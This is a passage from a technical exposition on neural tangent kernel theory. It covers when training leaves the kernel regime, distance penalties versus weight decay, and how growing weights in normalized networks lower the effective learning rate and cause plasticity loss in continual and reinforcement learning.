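from the start, provided the network is wide enough. A width of order $(2C+\log T)^4/\gamma^4$ then suffices for gradient descent to reach a loss of order $(\log T)^2/(\gamma^2T)$ after $T$ steps, without going more than four times as far as the distance formula gives for $\epsilon=1/T$. The gap between test loss and training loss is of order $(\log T)^2/(\gamma^2n)$. Compared with Ji and Telgarsky's width, this has a worse power of the logarithm but a much milder dependence on the margin, $\gamma^{-4}$ instead of $\gamma^{-8}$.

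Taheri and Thrampoulidis prove results about the loss, but these also imply a bound on how much the kernel changes. Substituting their distance and width into the two-layer calculation $2G\beta C^2R/\sqrt m$, with activation slopes and inputs no larger than 1, gives a change of at most $\gamma/(8\log T)$. So the kernel stays nearly constant up to any training time fixed before the width is chosen. Yu and colleagues cite both papers and do not dispute them. Their conclusion that NTK theory does not apply to classification is true of unlimited training but too broad for training that stops.

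### An estimate of when the kernel moves

The proofs are too conservative to tell us when a network of ordinary width leaves the kernel regime, but the distance formula suggests a rough answer. While the kernel is nearly constant, reaching a margin $q$ takes the weights a distance of about $q/\gamma$ from their start. The kernel changes by a fraction of order one when that distance is comparable to $\sqrt m$. The kernel therefore starts to move substantially when

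$$q \approx \gamma\sqrt m, \qquad\text{that is, at a loss of about } e^{-\gamma\sqrt m}.$$

This estimate is not a theorem, and it ignores constant factors, which matter a great deal in the exponent. The table gives the logistic loss on an example at that margin. An untrained network with output zero has a loss of 0.69.

| Width | Kernel margin 1 | Kernel margin 0.1 | Kernel margin 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
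| 100 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | $4\times10^{-44}$ | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-434}$ | $4\times10^{-44}$ | $5\times10^{-5}$ |

Reducing the kernel margin by a factor of ten has the same effect on when a network leaves the kernel regime as reducing its width by a factor of a hundred. With a margin of 1, a network of width 10,000 would never leave the kernel regime in practice. With a margin of 0.1, it would leave at a loss that long training runs on small datasets reach, and with a margin of 0.01, it would leave before fitting the data.

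We can check the estimate on the wide linear model from the previous section, because its kernel can be computed exactly. Its tangent kernel starts at 2, so with one example of size 1 the kernel margin is $\sqrt2$. For a width of 10,000, the estimate gives $q\approx141$, and the kernel actually doubles at $q=173$.

The estimate is less reliable when the margin is small. The linearized model's output can be wrong before the kernel has changed much, because its error grows like $D^2/\sqrt m$ while the output itself grows like $\gamma D$. The two become comparable at a margin of about $\gamma^2\sqrt m$, which is about 1 for $\gamma=0.1$ and a width of 10,000. A nearly unchanged kernel therefore does not guarantee that the linearized model's predictions are right, though the error estimate is a worst-case bound and real networks may do better.

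The kernel margin depends on the labels as well as the inputs. Ji and Telgarsky show that it can fall to order $1/\sqrt n$ for random labels. The estimate then becomes $q\approx\sqrt{m/n}$, so the network would need 100 times as many neurons as examples to keep its kernel fixed up to a margin of 10. Taheri and Thrampoulidis prove a kernel margin of order $1/d$ for the distribution that Wei and colleagues used, where the label depends on two of $d$ coordinates. If the true margin is no larger than that, a network of width 10,000 in 1,000 dimensions would have to change its kernel to fit the data.

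The margin grows only with the logarithm of training time, so doubling the time adds about 0.7 to it. Quadrupling the width doubles the margin that the network can reach with its initial kernel. A width chosen for one training run is therefore usually sufficient for a run ten times longer.

### A penalty on distance from the start

In 2026 Plenk and colleagues showed that a small change to the training objective restores the kernel account for all time. They add a penalty on the distance from the starting weights,

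$$E(\theta) + \frac\beta2\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2,$$

with $\beta>0$. Their Theorem 3.1 states that with high probability a wide enough network satisfies, for all inputs in a bounded region and all times $t\ge0$,

$$\big\|f(x;\theta_t) - f^{\text{lin}}(x;\theta^{\text{lin}}_t)\big\| \;\le\; C_2\,\frac{(\log m)^c}{\sqrt m},$$

where the linearized model trains on the same penalized objective. The loss has to be convex in the outputs, and its gradient has to be bounded wherever the loss is no larger than at the start. Cross-entropy with ordinary labels meets both conditions. Strong convexity, which cross-entropy lacks, is no longer necessary.

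The weights cannot go far because the penalty is zero at the start and gradient flow never raises the objective. At any time the penalty alone is therefore at most the starting loss $E(\theta_0)$, so

$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\| \;\le\; \sqrt{2E(\theta_0)/\beta}.$$

This holds at every width. If the outputs start near zero, the starting loss is about $n\log2$ and the distance is at most $1.2\sqrt{n/\beta}$. In the two-layer network with fixed output weights, a width well above $n/\beta$ then keeps the kernel nearly constant.

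Even if the weights stay in a ball, small errors could build up over unlimited time and separate the network from its linearization. Plenk and colleagues rule this out using the curvature of the penalized objective, which is the sum of three terms: the training signals times the network's second derivatives, a term that is never negative because the loss is convex, and $\beta$ in every direction from the penalty. Inside the ball, the network's second derivatives shrink with width like $(\log m)^c/\sqrt m$, so once the network is wide enough, the total curvature is at least $\beta/2$ in every direction. The gradient then decays at least as fast as $e^{-\beta t/2}$, and the weights converge after moving a finite distance. The same curvature shrinks the gap between the network and its linearization faster than errors can widen it.

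Requiring a convex loss excludes some losses. Plenk and colleagues give the example of squared error on the predicted probability, which is not convex in the logit. With one training point, a target of 0.5, $\beta=0.01$ and a starting logit of 5.5, the penalized objective has a local minimum at a logit of 0.98 and its global minimum at 5.24, so the global minimum does not alone determine where training ends.

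With the penalty, the lazy-training analysis predicts the final classifier. For two classes and a wide network,

$$f(x;\theta_\infty) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \frac1\beta\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_\infty(x,x_i)\,s_i, \qquad s_i = y_iu_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the training signal that remains at the end. The kernel in this formula is the limiting NTK, which we know before training, unlike the final kernel of an unpenalized homogeneous network. The signals no longer vanish, because a nonzero signal has to hold each weight in place against the pull of the penalty.

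Suppose that the kernel value is 1, the output starts at zero and the penalty coefficient is $\beta=0.01$. The final margin solves $q\,(1+e^q)=100$, which gives $q=3.4$ and a probability of 97% for the correct label. The weights have moved a distance of 3.4. Weakening the penalty a hundredfold, to $\beta=0.0001$, raises the margin to 7.2 and only about doubles the distance, so even a weak penalty stops the weights early. The penalty also limits the network's confidence and holds the features close to their random starting values. On a problem where the initial kernel generalizes badly, the penalized network would generalize badly too.

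### Label smoothing

The second half of Theorem 3.1 needs no penalty, but it requires every class to have a positive target probability, as in label smoothing, a common practice in which the correct class gets a target such as 0.95 instead of 1. The loss then has its minimum at a finite logit. For two classes with targets of 0.95 and 0.05, this logit is $\log(0.95/0.05)=2.9$, and the signal changes sign if the logit exceeds that value.

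Ordinary labels violate the left-hand inequality in the two-sided condition on the gradient, and label smoothing restores it. With smoothed labels, the loss on an example can stay bounded only if the network gives every class at least some minimum probability, and this keeps the gradient from becoming too small relative to the remaining loss.

However, the constant in this inequality can be extremely small. The proof bounds the probability of each class from below by $e^{-K_0/p}$, where $K_0$ is a bound on the total starting loss and $p$ is the target probability. With a single example, a starting loss of $\log2$ and $p=0.05$, this lower bound is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, and it falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. The theorem requires a larger width as the constant shrinks.

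Smoothing's more basic weakness is that it limits how large the logits become but not how far the weights must move to produce them. By the estimate above, a network of width 500 that has to reach a margin of 2.9 would change its kernel substantially if its kernel margin were below about 0.13. The distance penalty avoids this problem by letting the network leave difficult examples partly unfitted.

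The MNIST experiment of Plenk and colleagues is consistent with this. They repeated the odd-or-even task with a four-layer fully connected network and tracked the kernel at three inputs. With ordinary labels the kernel diverged, as Yu and colleagues had found. With label smoothing and no penalty it converged, but to values clearly different from its initial ones. With a penalty of $\beta=0.01$ it hardly moved, even at fairly small width. The comparison covers the kernel but not accuracy, so it does not show how much the penalty reduces performance, if at all.

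### Decay toward zero is a different penalty

Weight decay as practitioners normally use it penalizes $\frac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$, the squared distance from zero. The formula looks almost the same, but this penalty does not keep the kernel constant. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with $L_2$ regularization*, worked out what it does to a homogeneous network of order $L$ in the infinite-width limit:

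$$K_t(x,x') = e^{-2(L-1)\lambda t}\,K_0(x,x'), \qquad \frac{df_t(x)}{dt} = \sum_j K_t(x,x_j)\,s_j(t) - \lambda L\,f_t(x).$$

The first equation follows from the scaling of homogeneous networks. In a very wide network, the initial weight vector is very long, and the gradient of the loss moves it only a distance of order 1. Weight decay has a much larger effect, shrinking every weight by the factor $e^{-\lambda t}$. Rescaling the weights by $c$ multiplies the kernel of an $L$-layer network by $c^{2L-2}$, so in a four-layer network the kernel has fallen by a factor of about 400 at time $1/\lambda$, with its shape unchanged. The infinite-width network therefore still follows a kernel equation that we can solve in advance, but its kernel shrinks toward zero.

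As the kernel shrinks, the training signal changes the network's output less and less, while the last term keeps pulling that output toward zero. For $L>1$ the output eventually goes to zero, and the network loses what it learned. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari derive this for squared loss and expect it for other common losses. Their derivation assumes a conjecture about how certain products of derivatives scale with width. Researchers have proved the conjecture for polynomial activations and checked it numerically for others.

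The same behavior follows from counting the cost of the weights. In a two-layer ReLU network with the factor $1/\sqrt m$ and inputs of length 1,

$$|f(x)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_j|a_j|\,\|w_j\| \;\le\; \frac{\|\theta\|^2}{2\sqrt m},$$

so an output of size $q$ costs a penalty of at least $\lambda\sqrt m\,q$. With one training example, the logistic loss falls by at most $q/2$ in return. If $\lambda\sqrt m$ is above one half, an output of zero minimizes the objective. At a width of 10,000 this happens for any $\lambda$ above 0.005. Widening the network at a fixed $\lambda$ therefore brings it closer to zero output, whereas widening it at a fixed $\beta$ brings it closer to its linearization.

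Plenk and colleagues note that their proof does not carry over to decay toward zero because it relies on the penalty being zero at the start. There, the penalty starts at half the squared length of the initial weights, which grows with the size of the network, so a decreasing objective puts almost no limit on how far the weights have moved.

Because of this decay toward zero, Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari also predict that performance peaks at a time of order $1/\lambda$ and then deteriorates. In their experiments, which included a fully connected network with three hidden layers trained on 512 MNIST images, the number of steps needed to get within half a percentage point of the best test accuracy was inversely proportional to $\lambda$. This held over six orders of magnitude in the product of $\lambda$ and the step size.

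At finite width and small $\lambda$, the regularized loss no longer favors zero output. Weight decay then shrinks the initial weights until the part that fits the data is no longer small by comparison. After that, the kernel's shape can change as well as its scale. The diagonal network of Lyu, Jin and colleagues leaves the $L_2$ solution in this way. Weight decay can thus end the kernel regime even though it stops the weights from growing.

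## Normalized networks without weight decay, whose growing weights slow learning

Under logistic loss, weights grow because larger weights give larger outputs and therefore a lower loss. Most modern networks contain normalization layers, which make the output independent of the size of most weights. These weights grow anyway, because training takes steps of finite size. Growing weights make the tangent kernel diverge in a homogeneous network but shrink in a normalized one.

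### Why the size of the weights stops mattering

Take one neuron with incoming weights $w$ and a mini-batch of inputs $x_1,\dots,x_B$. Batch normalization replaces the neuron's value $w\cdot x_b$ with

$$\gamma\,\frac{w\cdot x_b-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $w\cdot x_b$ over the batch, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a trainable scale and offset. Multiplying $w$ by a positive number $c$ multiplies $w\cdot x_b$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by $c$ as well, and the factors cancel. Layer normalization takes the mean and standard deviation over the neurons of a layer, for one input at a time, so the factors cancel only if all the layer's weights change by the same factor. Weight normalization explicitly divides each neuron's weight vector by its length.

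Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, treat all these methods together. They call a weight vector scale-invariant if multiplying it by any $c>0$, with all other weights fixed, leaves the loss unchanged. Standard implementations break this invariance slightly by adding a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, but the effect is negligible unless the variance is tiny.

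### The gradient and the kernel

A scale-invariant function is homogeneous of order zero, so we can differentiate it in the same way as the homogeneous networks. Start from $f(x;cw)=f(x;w)$, leaving the other weights out of the notation. Differentiating with respect to $c$ and setting $c=1$ gives

$$w\cdot\nabla_w f(x;w)=0,$$

so the gradient is always perpendicular to the weights. Differentiating with respect to $w$ instead gives $c\,\nabla f(x;cw)=\nabla f(x;w)$. Write $\rho=\|w\|$ for the norm of the layer's weights and $v=w/\rho$ for their direction. Then

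$$\nabla_w f(x;w)=\frac1\rho\,\nabla f(x;v),\qquad K^{(w)}(x,x')=\frac{1}{\rho^2}\,K^{(v)}(x,x'),$$

where $K^{(w)}$ is the layer's part of the tangent kernel, the inner product of the gradients with respect to that layer's weights. The gradient shrinks like one over the norm and the layer's part of the kernel like one over the squared norm. This is the earlier formula $K=\rho^{2L-2}K_u$ with $L=0$. Doubling the weights of a normalized layer therefore divides that layer's part of the kernel by 4.

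The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the output gradients, so it too is perpendicular to $w$ and shrinks like $1/\rho$.

### Growth from finite steps

A gradient step of size $\eta$ moves the weights at right angles to themselves. By Pythagoras' theorem,

$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2=\|w_t\|^2+\eta^2\,\|\nabla_w\mathcal L(w_t)\|^2.$$

The squared norm grows by the squared length of each step, so it can never decrease. Under gradient flow, by contrast,

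$$\frac{d}{dt}\|w\|^2=-2\,w\cdot\nabla_w\mathcal L(w)=0,$$

and the norm is exactly constant.

The two results agree in the limit of small steps. Covering a training time $T$ takes $T/\eta$ steps, and each adds a term proportional to $\eta^2$, so the total growth is proportional to $\eta$ and goes to zero as $\eta$ does. A lazy-training analysis based on gradient flow, such as that of Jacot and colleagues or Chizat and colleagues, therefore does not include this growth. Growth under logistic loss, however, happens even with infinitely small steps.

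To see how the growth affects learning, divide the update by the norm. Arora and colleagues show that the direction of the weights follows

$$v_{t+1}=\Pi\Big(v_t-\frac{\eta}{\rho_t^2}\,\nabla\mathcal L(v_t)\Big),\qquad \rho_{t+1}^2=\rho_t^2+\frac{\eta^2}{\rho_t^2}\,\|\nabla\mathcal L(v_t)\|^2,$$

where $\Pi$ rescales a vector to length 1. The direction is all that matters to the network's output, and it moves with a step size of $\eta/\rho_t^2$, the effective learning rate. Making the starting weights $C$ times larger has the same effect as dividing the step size by $C^2$.

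### A worked example

Suppose that the weights start with norm 1, the step size is 0.1, and the gradient on the unit sphere, $\nabla\mathcal L(v_t)$, always has length 1. This is a reasonable picture of training in which noise from the choice of mini-batch dominates the gradient. The squared norm $G=\rho^2$ then grows by $0.01/G$ per step, so $G^2$ grows by almost exactly 0.02 per step, and

$$\rho_t\approx(1+0.02\,t)^{1/4}.$$

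| Steps | Weight norm | Effective learning rate | Layer's part of the kernel, relative to the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.058 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 0.022 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 3.8 | 0.0071 | 0.071 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 0.00071 | 0.0071 |

The norm grows only like $t^{1/4}$, but the effective learning rate falls like $1/\sqrt t$. After 10,000 steps, the norm has nearly quadrupled and the layer learns 14 times more slowly than at the start.

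A gradient-flow analysis would assign these 10,000 steps a training time of $0.1\times10{,}000=1000$, but the effective learning rates add up to only 132. The analysis would therefore overestimate the training time by a factor of 7.6, even if the kernel on the sphere never changed shape. For a pattern in the data with a kernel eigenvalue of 0.01, it predicts that the error falls to $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005% of its starting value, but the error actually falls only to $e^{-1.3}$, or 27%.

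Adam and similar optimizers take steps whose length depends little on the size of the gradient. If every step had length exactly $\eta$ and stayed perpendicular to the weights, the squared norm would grow by $\eta^2$ per step, so the norm $\rho$ would grow like $\sqrt t$. Because such steps don't shrink with the gradient, their effective learning rate is $\eta/\rho$, which also falls like $1/\sqrt t$. In the example it would reach 0.01 after 10,000 steps. Adam's real steps are only roughly perpendicular, because it rescales each weight's update separately.

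### A theorem in which the decay helps

Standard convergence proofs for gradient descent assume a step size small enough for the curvature of the loss, which nobody knows in advance. Arora and colleagues prove that scale-invariant weights need no such tuning. These weights can have any fixed step size $\eta_w>0$, and they tune the step size only for the other weights, such as the scales $\gamma$ and offsets $\beta$. With full-batch gradient descent, the smallest gradient in $T$ steps is then at most of order $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the rate for well-tuned steps. They measure the gradient with the scale-invariant weights rescaled to length 1, because otherwise growth in the weights alone would shrink it.

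If the step size is too large for the curvature, training is unstable at first and the gradients are large. The norm then grows quickly, which brings the effective learning rate down. Once it is below a threshold, every step lowers the loss by at least

$$\frac{\eta_w}{2}\,\|\nabla_w\mathcal L\|^2=\frac{\|w_{t+1}\|^2-\|w_t\|^2}{2\eta_w}.$$

From then on, the squared norm grows in total by at most $2\eta_w$ times the remaining fall in the loss. If the step size is 0.1 and the loss can fall by another 2, the squared norm grows by at most 0.4. The norm therefore levels off, and the effective learning rate settles at a positive value.

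With mini-batches, noise keeps the gradient from vanishing, so the weight norm continues to grow, as in the worked example. The effective learning rate then falls no faster than about $1/\sqrt T$, the usual schedule for noisy gradients. Arora and colleagues prove that the squared gradient goes to zero at a rate of about $1/\sqrt T$, again without tuning $\eta_w$.

Their proofs need a smooth loss, which rules out ReLU, and concern only training. In their experiments, the best test accuracy still required a tuned learning rate, although a wider range of rates worked well. The automatic tuning can only lower the effective learning rate.

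That last limitation matters little if the loss stays the same. But if the task changes, the loss jumps and can fall again, so each new task allows the squared norm to grow further. The effective learning rate does not recover between tasks.

### Learning after the targets change

In continual learning, a network trains on a sequence of tasks. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and both its data and its training targets shift as its behavior changes. Networks in both settings often lose plasticity, meaning they learn a new task more slowly or less well than a freshly initialized network would. *SingularClip* (2026) names the decay of the effective learning rate as one of three recently characterized mechanisms of plasticity loss, another being neurons that almost never activate. It lists three remedies for this decay: weight decay, a penalty on distance from the starting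 weights, and periodically shrinking the weights back to a fixed norm. Plenk and colleagues also penalized distance from the starting weights, which restored the kernel account.

To isolate the mechanism, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, trained a small convolutional network to memorize random labels for CIFAR-10 images. They then assigned new random labels and continued training from the same weights, repeating this 500 times. Without normalization, the weights and the gradients of the output both grew, until the gradients became unstable. With layer normalization, the weights grew and the gradients shrank sharply. Both networks got worse at memorizing new labels.

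The researchers then rescaled the normalized network's weights to their starting norm after every relabeling. Rescaling doesn't change the output of a scale-invariant network, so the network keeps what it has learned. Even after hundreds of relabelings, the rescaled network learned new labels as well as a freshly initialized one. Because rescaling changes only the effective learning rate, this result is strong evidence that the norm caused the loss of plasticity in this setting.

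Their method, Normalize-and-Project, inserts layer normalization before every nonlinearity and regularly rescales each layer's weights to their starting norm. This keeps weight growth from changing the effective step size, so it matches the one the researchers set. Rescaling after every step or every thousand steps gave nearly identical results for their reinforcement learning agent.

They confirmed the equivalence by training two copies of a network on the same data with Adam, one with free weights and one with rescaled weights. When they set each layer's step size in the rescaled copy to match the effective learning rate in the free copy, the two followed identical paths, as the theory requires. When they used a single correction for all layers instead, the paths differed only slightly.

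The reinforcement learning tests used Rainbow, an agent that learns to estimate the value of each possible action, on Atari video games. In one test, an agent played ten games in sequence for 20 million frames each, then repeated the sequence. The standard agent did poorly on every game the second time. With Normalize-and-Project, the agent learned about as well on its second visit to each game as a freshly initialized network. All agents reset their optimizer and restarted their learning rate schedule at each change of game, so a schedule alone did not prevent the standard agent's poor performance.

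On single games, a Rainbow agent with a constant effective learning rate often scored lower than one whose weights grew freely, and in some games it failed to improve at all. Lowering the step size linearly from 0.0000625 to 0.000001 closed the gap. With Adam-like steps, a sixtyfold growth in the weight norm would produce the same decay. Ending the decay halfway through training worked best overall. With that schedule, Normalize-and-Project beat the standard agent, with and without layer normalization, across 57 games.

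Lyle and colleagues conclude that some parts of the value estimates can be learned only at a small effective learning rate. This would also explain why weight decay often harms such agents, since it keeps the weight norm small and the effective learning rate high. Weight growth therefore provides a necessary decay in the effective learning rate, but nobody chose the schedule, and it does not restart when the task changes.

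On tasks that do not change, rescaling the weights reduced accuracy very little, if at all. Accuracy with rescaling was 94.64% on CIFAR-10, against 94.65% for the baseline, and 77.26% on ImageNet, against 77.08%. A language model with 400 million parameters predicted 45.7% of tokens correctly with rescaling, compared with 44.8% for its baseline.

### Tangent kernels in networks that have stopped learning

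When the weight norm grows, the scale of the kernel changes, and rescaling the weights or raising the step size undoes this. The kernel can also change shape and become close to zero in many directions, which a larger step size cannot repair. For squared loss, a small gradient step reduces the loss by an amount proportional to $r^\top K_t\,r$, where $r$ is the vector of current errors and $K_t$ is the current kernel. The errors on a new task can point in any direction, so such a kernel will be unable to correct many of them.

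*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares the tangent kernels of a freshly initialized network and three that had lost plasticity, computed on batches of 64 inputs. One of the three had trained for a few hundred steps on regression targets with a large average value. The other two, one with ReLU and one with leaky ReLU activations, had memorized a series of random labelings. In all three, the kernel values between different inputs nearly formed a low-rank matrix. The kernel of the network trained on regression targets was nearly a diagonal matrix plus a rank-1 matrix, so any correction to one output shifted all the others in much the same way.

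Large targets and dead neurons caused these kernels, not growing weights under normalization. In a separate experiment that trained networks on repeated relabelings for 15 million steps, the normalized networks got smoothly worse at new tasks as their norm grew. They addressed both problems by combining layer normalization with a small $L_2$ penalty on the weights. This worked on all their classification tasks, but the penalty interfered with learning on Atari, as one would expect from their later work on effective learning rates.

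Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, calculated how much of the kernel has to survive. In a linearized network, $k$ steps of size $\eta$ multiply the error along an eigenvector by $(1-\eta\lambda)^k$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. To shrink that error by a factor $g<1$ within the $k$ steps allowed for a task, the eigenvalue must be at least about

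$$\lambda_{\min}\approx\frac{\log(1/g)}{\eta\,k}.$$

Shrinking the error along a direction a thousandfold in 1,000 steps of size 0.1 requires a kernel eigenvalue of at least 0.07. If every layer were normalized and the weights had grown as in the worked example, the kernel would be 14 times smaller, and only directions that started with an eigenvalue of at least about 1 would still meet this requirement.

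Prakash and colleagues also showed that this failure can occur even when the NTK does not change. They trained a linearized ReLU network on Permuted MNIST, in which each new task shuffles the pixels of every image in a new fixed order. At infinite width, the NTK matrix is the same for every shuffling. With cross-entropy, however, the kernel that governs learning is also weighted by the curvature of the loss, which shrinks as predictions become more confident. The number of this weighted kernel's eigenvalues above the threshold fell over the sequence of tasks, as did training accuracy.

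Ordinary networks in their experiments also lost plasticity on all four benchmarks. Layer normalization with an $L_2$ penalty prevented this on all but Permuted MNIST. Combining an $L_2$ penalty with a penalty that keeps each layer's activations from collapsing into a few directions prevented it on all four.

### Kernel rank as a warning sign

Researchers often summarize the tangent kernel by its rank, usually the number of eigenvalues needed to account for 99% of its total energy. This can mislead, because a network may be unable to learn a new task even when its kernel has nearly full rank. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) constructed an example in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. Their network has one hidden layer, output weights of zero, and $n$ possible inputs. The hidden layer responds equally strongly to $n-2$ of the inputs and not at all to the other two. The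 new task asks for an output of $+1$ on one of the two ignored inputs, $-1$ on the other, and zero everywhere else. With 1,000 inputs, 998 of the kernel's eigenvalues are equal and positive, but the error lies entirely in the two remaining directions, so the gradient is zero. On this task, a wide enough randomly initialized network would remove most of the loss in a single step.

They also tested the rank on small networks trained on a slowly changing regression problem. Given two saved versions of a network, the kernel's rank identified the one that would learn faster in about 77% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Their own measure was right about 99% of the time. It multiplies the squared gradient divided by the loss by a factor for how much the gradient varies between mini-batches. For squared loss, the squared gradient divided by the loss is proportional to

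$$\frac{r^\top K_t\,r}{r^\top r},$$

which is the size of the kernel in the direction of the current errors. So the tangent kernel does contain the relevant information, but its rank discards it. The rank also does not change when the whole kernel shrinks, so it cannot detect a slowdown caused purely by growing weights.

The tangent kernel's rank depends on the inputs as well as the network, so it can drop even when the network has lost nothing. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) tracked this rank in ten continual settings. None of the neuroevolution methods, which improve networks through random variation and selection instead of gradients, lost rank. But in one environment, the rank for every method changed with the size of the room, because a random walk in the larger room passes fewer distinct views.

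### Slow learning with other causes

An agent's gradients can also shrink for reasons unrelated to its weights. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, analyzed agents that store all their past experience and train on random samples from it. After $k$ episodes, the newest one makes up only $1/k$ of the data. If the network has already fitted the rest, the gradient at the start of the next round is $1/k$ times the gradient on the new episode, plus a term from changes in the targets. This term vanishes only for the last step of an episode, so the $1/k$ decay is exact only there. To counter the decay, they propose sampling recent experience more often. They also point out that the usual guarantee of a full-rank kernel relies on random weights, which an agent has only at the start of training, but they do not measure whether the rank falls.

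Normalized networks can also lose plasticity through a downward drift in the values that neurons receive before the activation function. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) studied this drift on Continual ImageNet, a series of two-class image problems, where a network with layer normalization lost 17.8 points. A centering step aimed at the drift reduced the loss to 1.3 points, contrary to the researchers' prediction before the run. The shrinking effective learning rate was therefore not the main cause there.

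On Permuted MNIST, however, the same network still lost about 10.7 points when they blocked every path they had identified for the drift. Batch-normalized networks lost 11.0 and 9.3 points on the two benchmarks, and fixing the offset after normalization at zero slightly increased the losses. The effective learning rate might explain some of the remaining loss, but these experiments do not test that.

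### Raising the effective learning rate again

If a falling effective learning rate freezes a network's features, raising it should make them change again. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* on networks first trained on part of a dataset, which usually generalize worse than networks trained on all the data from the start. The researchers trained convolutional networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the full dataset for another 70, and raised the learning rate at the start of the second phase.

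The researchers measured changes in the hidden features by the similarities between inputs and by which neurons were active. In the second phase, raising the learning rate changed the features much less when the weights could grow freely than when they held the norm fixed, although the updates were about the same size. With a fixed norm, the final test accuracy no longer depended on how much data the network had seen in the first phase.

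Lyle and colleagues connect this to the lazy and rich regimes, since the ratio of the learning rate to the weight norm helps determine which regime a network trains in. But under gradient flow, a smaller effective learning rate only makes the weights follow the same path more slowly, so with enough time the features would change just as much. In a run with a limited number of steps, a network whose weights have grown does behave like a lazy one, but it keeps the kernel that earlier training produced, not the one it had at initialization.

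However, the Atari agents in the same study became unstable in some games at high learning rates. They did better when the rate rose repeatedly early in training and then stayed low.

### What remains of the kernel account

Suppose that every layer is scale-invariant and, for simplicity, that all have the same norm $\rho_t$. If the direction of the weights stays near its starting value $v_0$, the kernel keeps its shape and only its scale changes. For squared loss with small steps,

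$$r(t)=e^{-K_{v_0}\tau_t}\,r(0),\qquad \tau_t=\sum_{s<t}\frac{\eta}{\rho_s^2}.$$

This is the original kernel solution with the training time replaced by $\tau_t$, the sum of the effective learning rates. The solution remains valid when the weights grow, since their growth only makes $\tau_t$ increase more slowly. Recording the norm during training is enough to correct for this. If the layers have different norms, each layer's part of the kernel shrinks at a different rate, so the kernel's shape also changes.

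The condition on the direction is harder to meet. Each step is perpendicular to the weights, so the angle $\phi_t$ by which it turns them satisfies $\cos\phi_t=\|w_t\|/\|w_{t+1}\|$. Multiplying over all steps gives

$$\frac{\|w_T\|}{\|w_0\|}=\prod_{t<T}\frac{1}{\cos\phi_t}.$$

The norm therefore reflects how much the direction has moved, although back-and-forth steps can cancel. Steps made of pure mini-batch noise do not cancel in this way. They average to zero, so on average $w_T\cdot w_0$ stays equal to $\|w_0\|^2$, and the cosine of the angle between the first and last weights is about $\|w_0\|/\|w_T\|$. If noise alone has doubled the norm, the weights have turned by about 60 degrees. In the worked example they turn by about 75 degrees, far too much for the kernel to keep its initial shape. Unless the steps mostly cancel, a normalized layer whose norm has grown noticeably is not training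 lazily.

The kernel account holds when the weights start large enough. If the weights in the example start with norm 10 instead of 1, the effective learning rate starts at 0.001 and barely changes over 10,000 steps, and noise rotates the weights by only about 6 degrees. Making the network very wide has the same effect under the NTK scaling, because a layer with $m^2$ weights of typical size 1 has a norm of about $m$. The drawback is that the effective learning rate is small from the start.

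Rescaling the weights to a fixed norm keeps the kernel's scale constant but makes its shape change faster, because the weights change direction faster when their norm doesn't grow. With a fixed norm of 1 and the same noise, the average cosine between the current and initial weights falls below 0.01 within 1,000 steps. Normalize-and-Project thus preserves a network's ability to learn by keeping it out of the lazy regime.

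The output layer is usually not scale-invariant. Normalize-and-Project, for instance, leaves out normalization before the final softmax, and the size of the output weights still determines the size of the logits. Under cross-entropy these weights can grow even with infinitely small steps, as in a homogeneous network. For one normalized hidden layer with weight norm $\rho$, features $h(x)$ and output $f(x)=a\cdot h(x)$, the tangent kernel is

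$$K(x,x')=h(x)\cdot h(x')+\frac{\|a\|^2}{\rho^2}\,\hat K(x,x'),$$

where $\hat K$ is the hidden layer's part when both weight vectors have length 1. Growth in the hidden weights shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone, so the kernel changes shape even if no direction moves. If the two terms start out equal and $\rho$ grows as in the worked example while $\|a\|$ stays fixed, the output layer's share of the kernel rises from 50% to 93%. The network then trains almost like a linear classifier on features that have nearly stopped changing.

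## Normalized networks with weight decay, whose weights settle at a balance or oscillate

Most people who train normalized networks also use weight decay, which shortens the weights while gradient steps lengthen them. The norm that grew without limit in the previous section can therefore level off. But the direction of the weights keeps moving, and the balance can break down once the gradients become small.

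### Where growth and decay cancel

With step size $\eta$ and decay coefficient $\lambda$, one update is

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L(w_t).$$

Write $\rho$ for the weight norm and $g$ for the length of the gradient on the unit sphere. Adding decay to the earlier equation for the squared norm gives

$$\rho_{t+1}^2=(1-\eta\lambda)^2\rho_t^2+\frac{\eta^2g^2}{\rho_t^2}.$$

Each step, decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\rho^2$ from the squared norm and the gradient adds $\eta^2g^2/\rho^2$. The two cancel when

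$$\rho^4=\frac{\eta\,g^2}{2\lambda},\qquad \frac{\eta}{\rho^2}=\frac{\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}}{g}.$$

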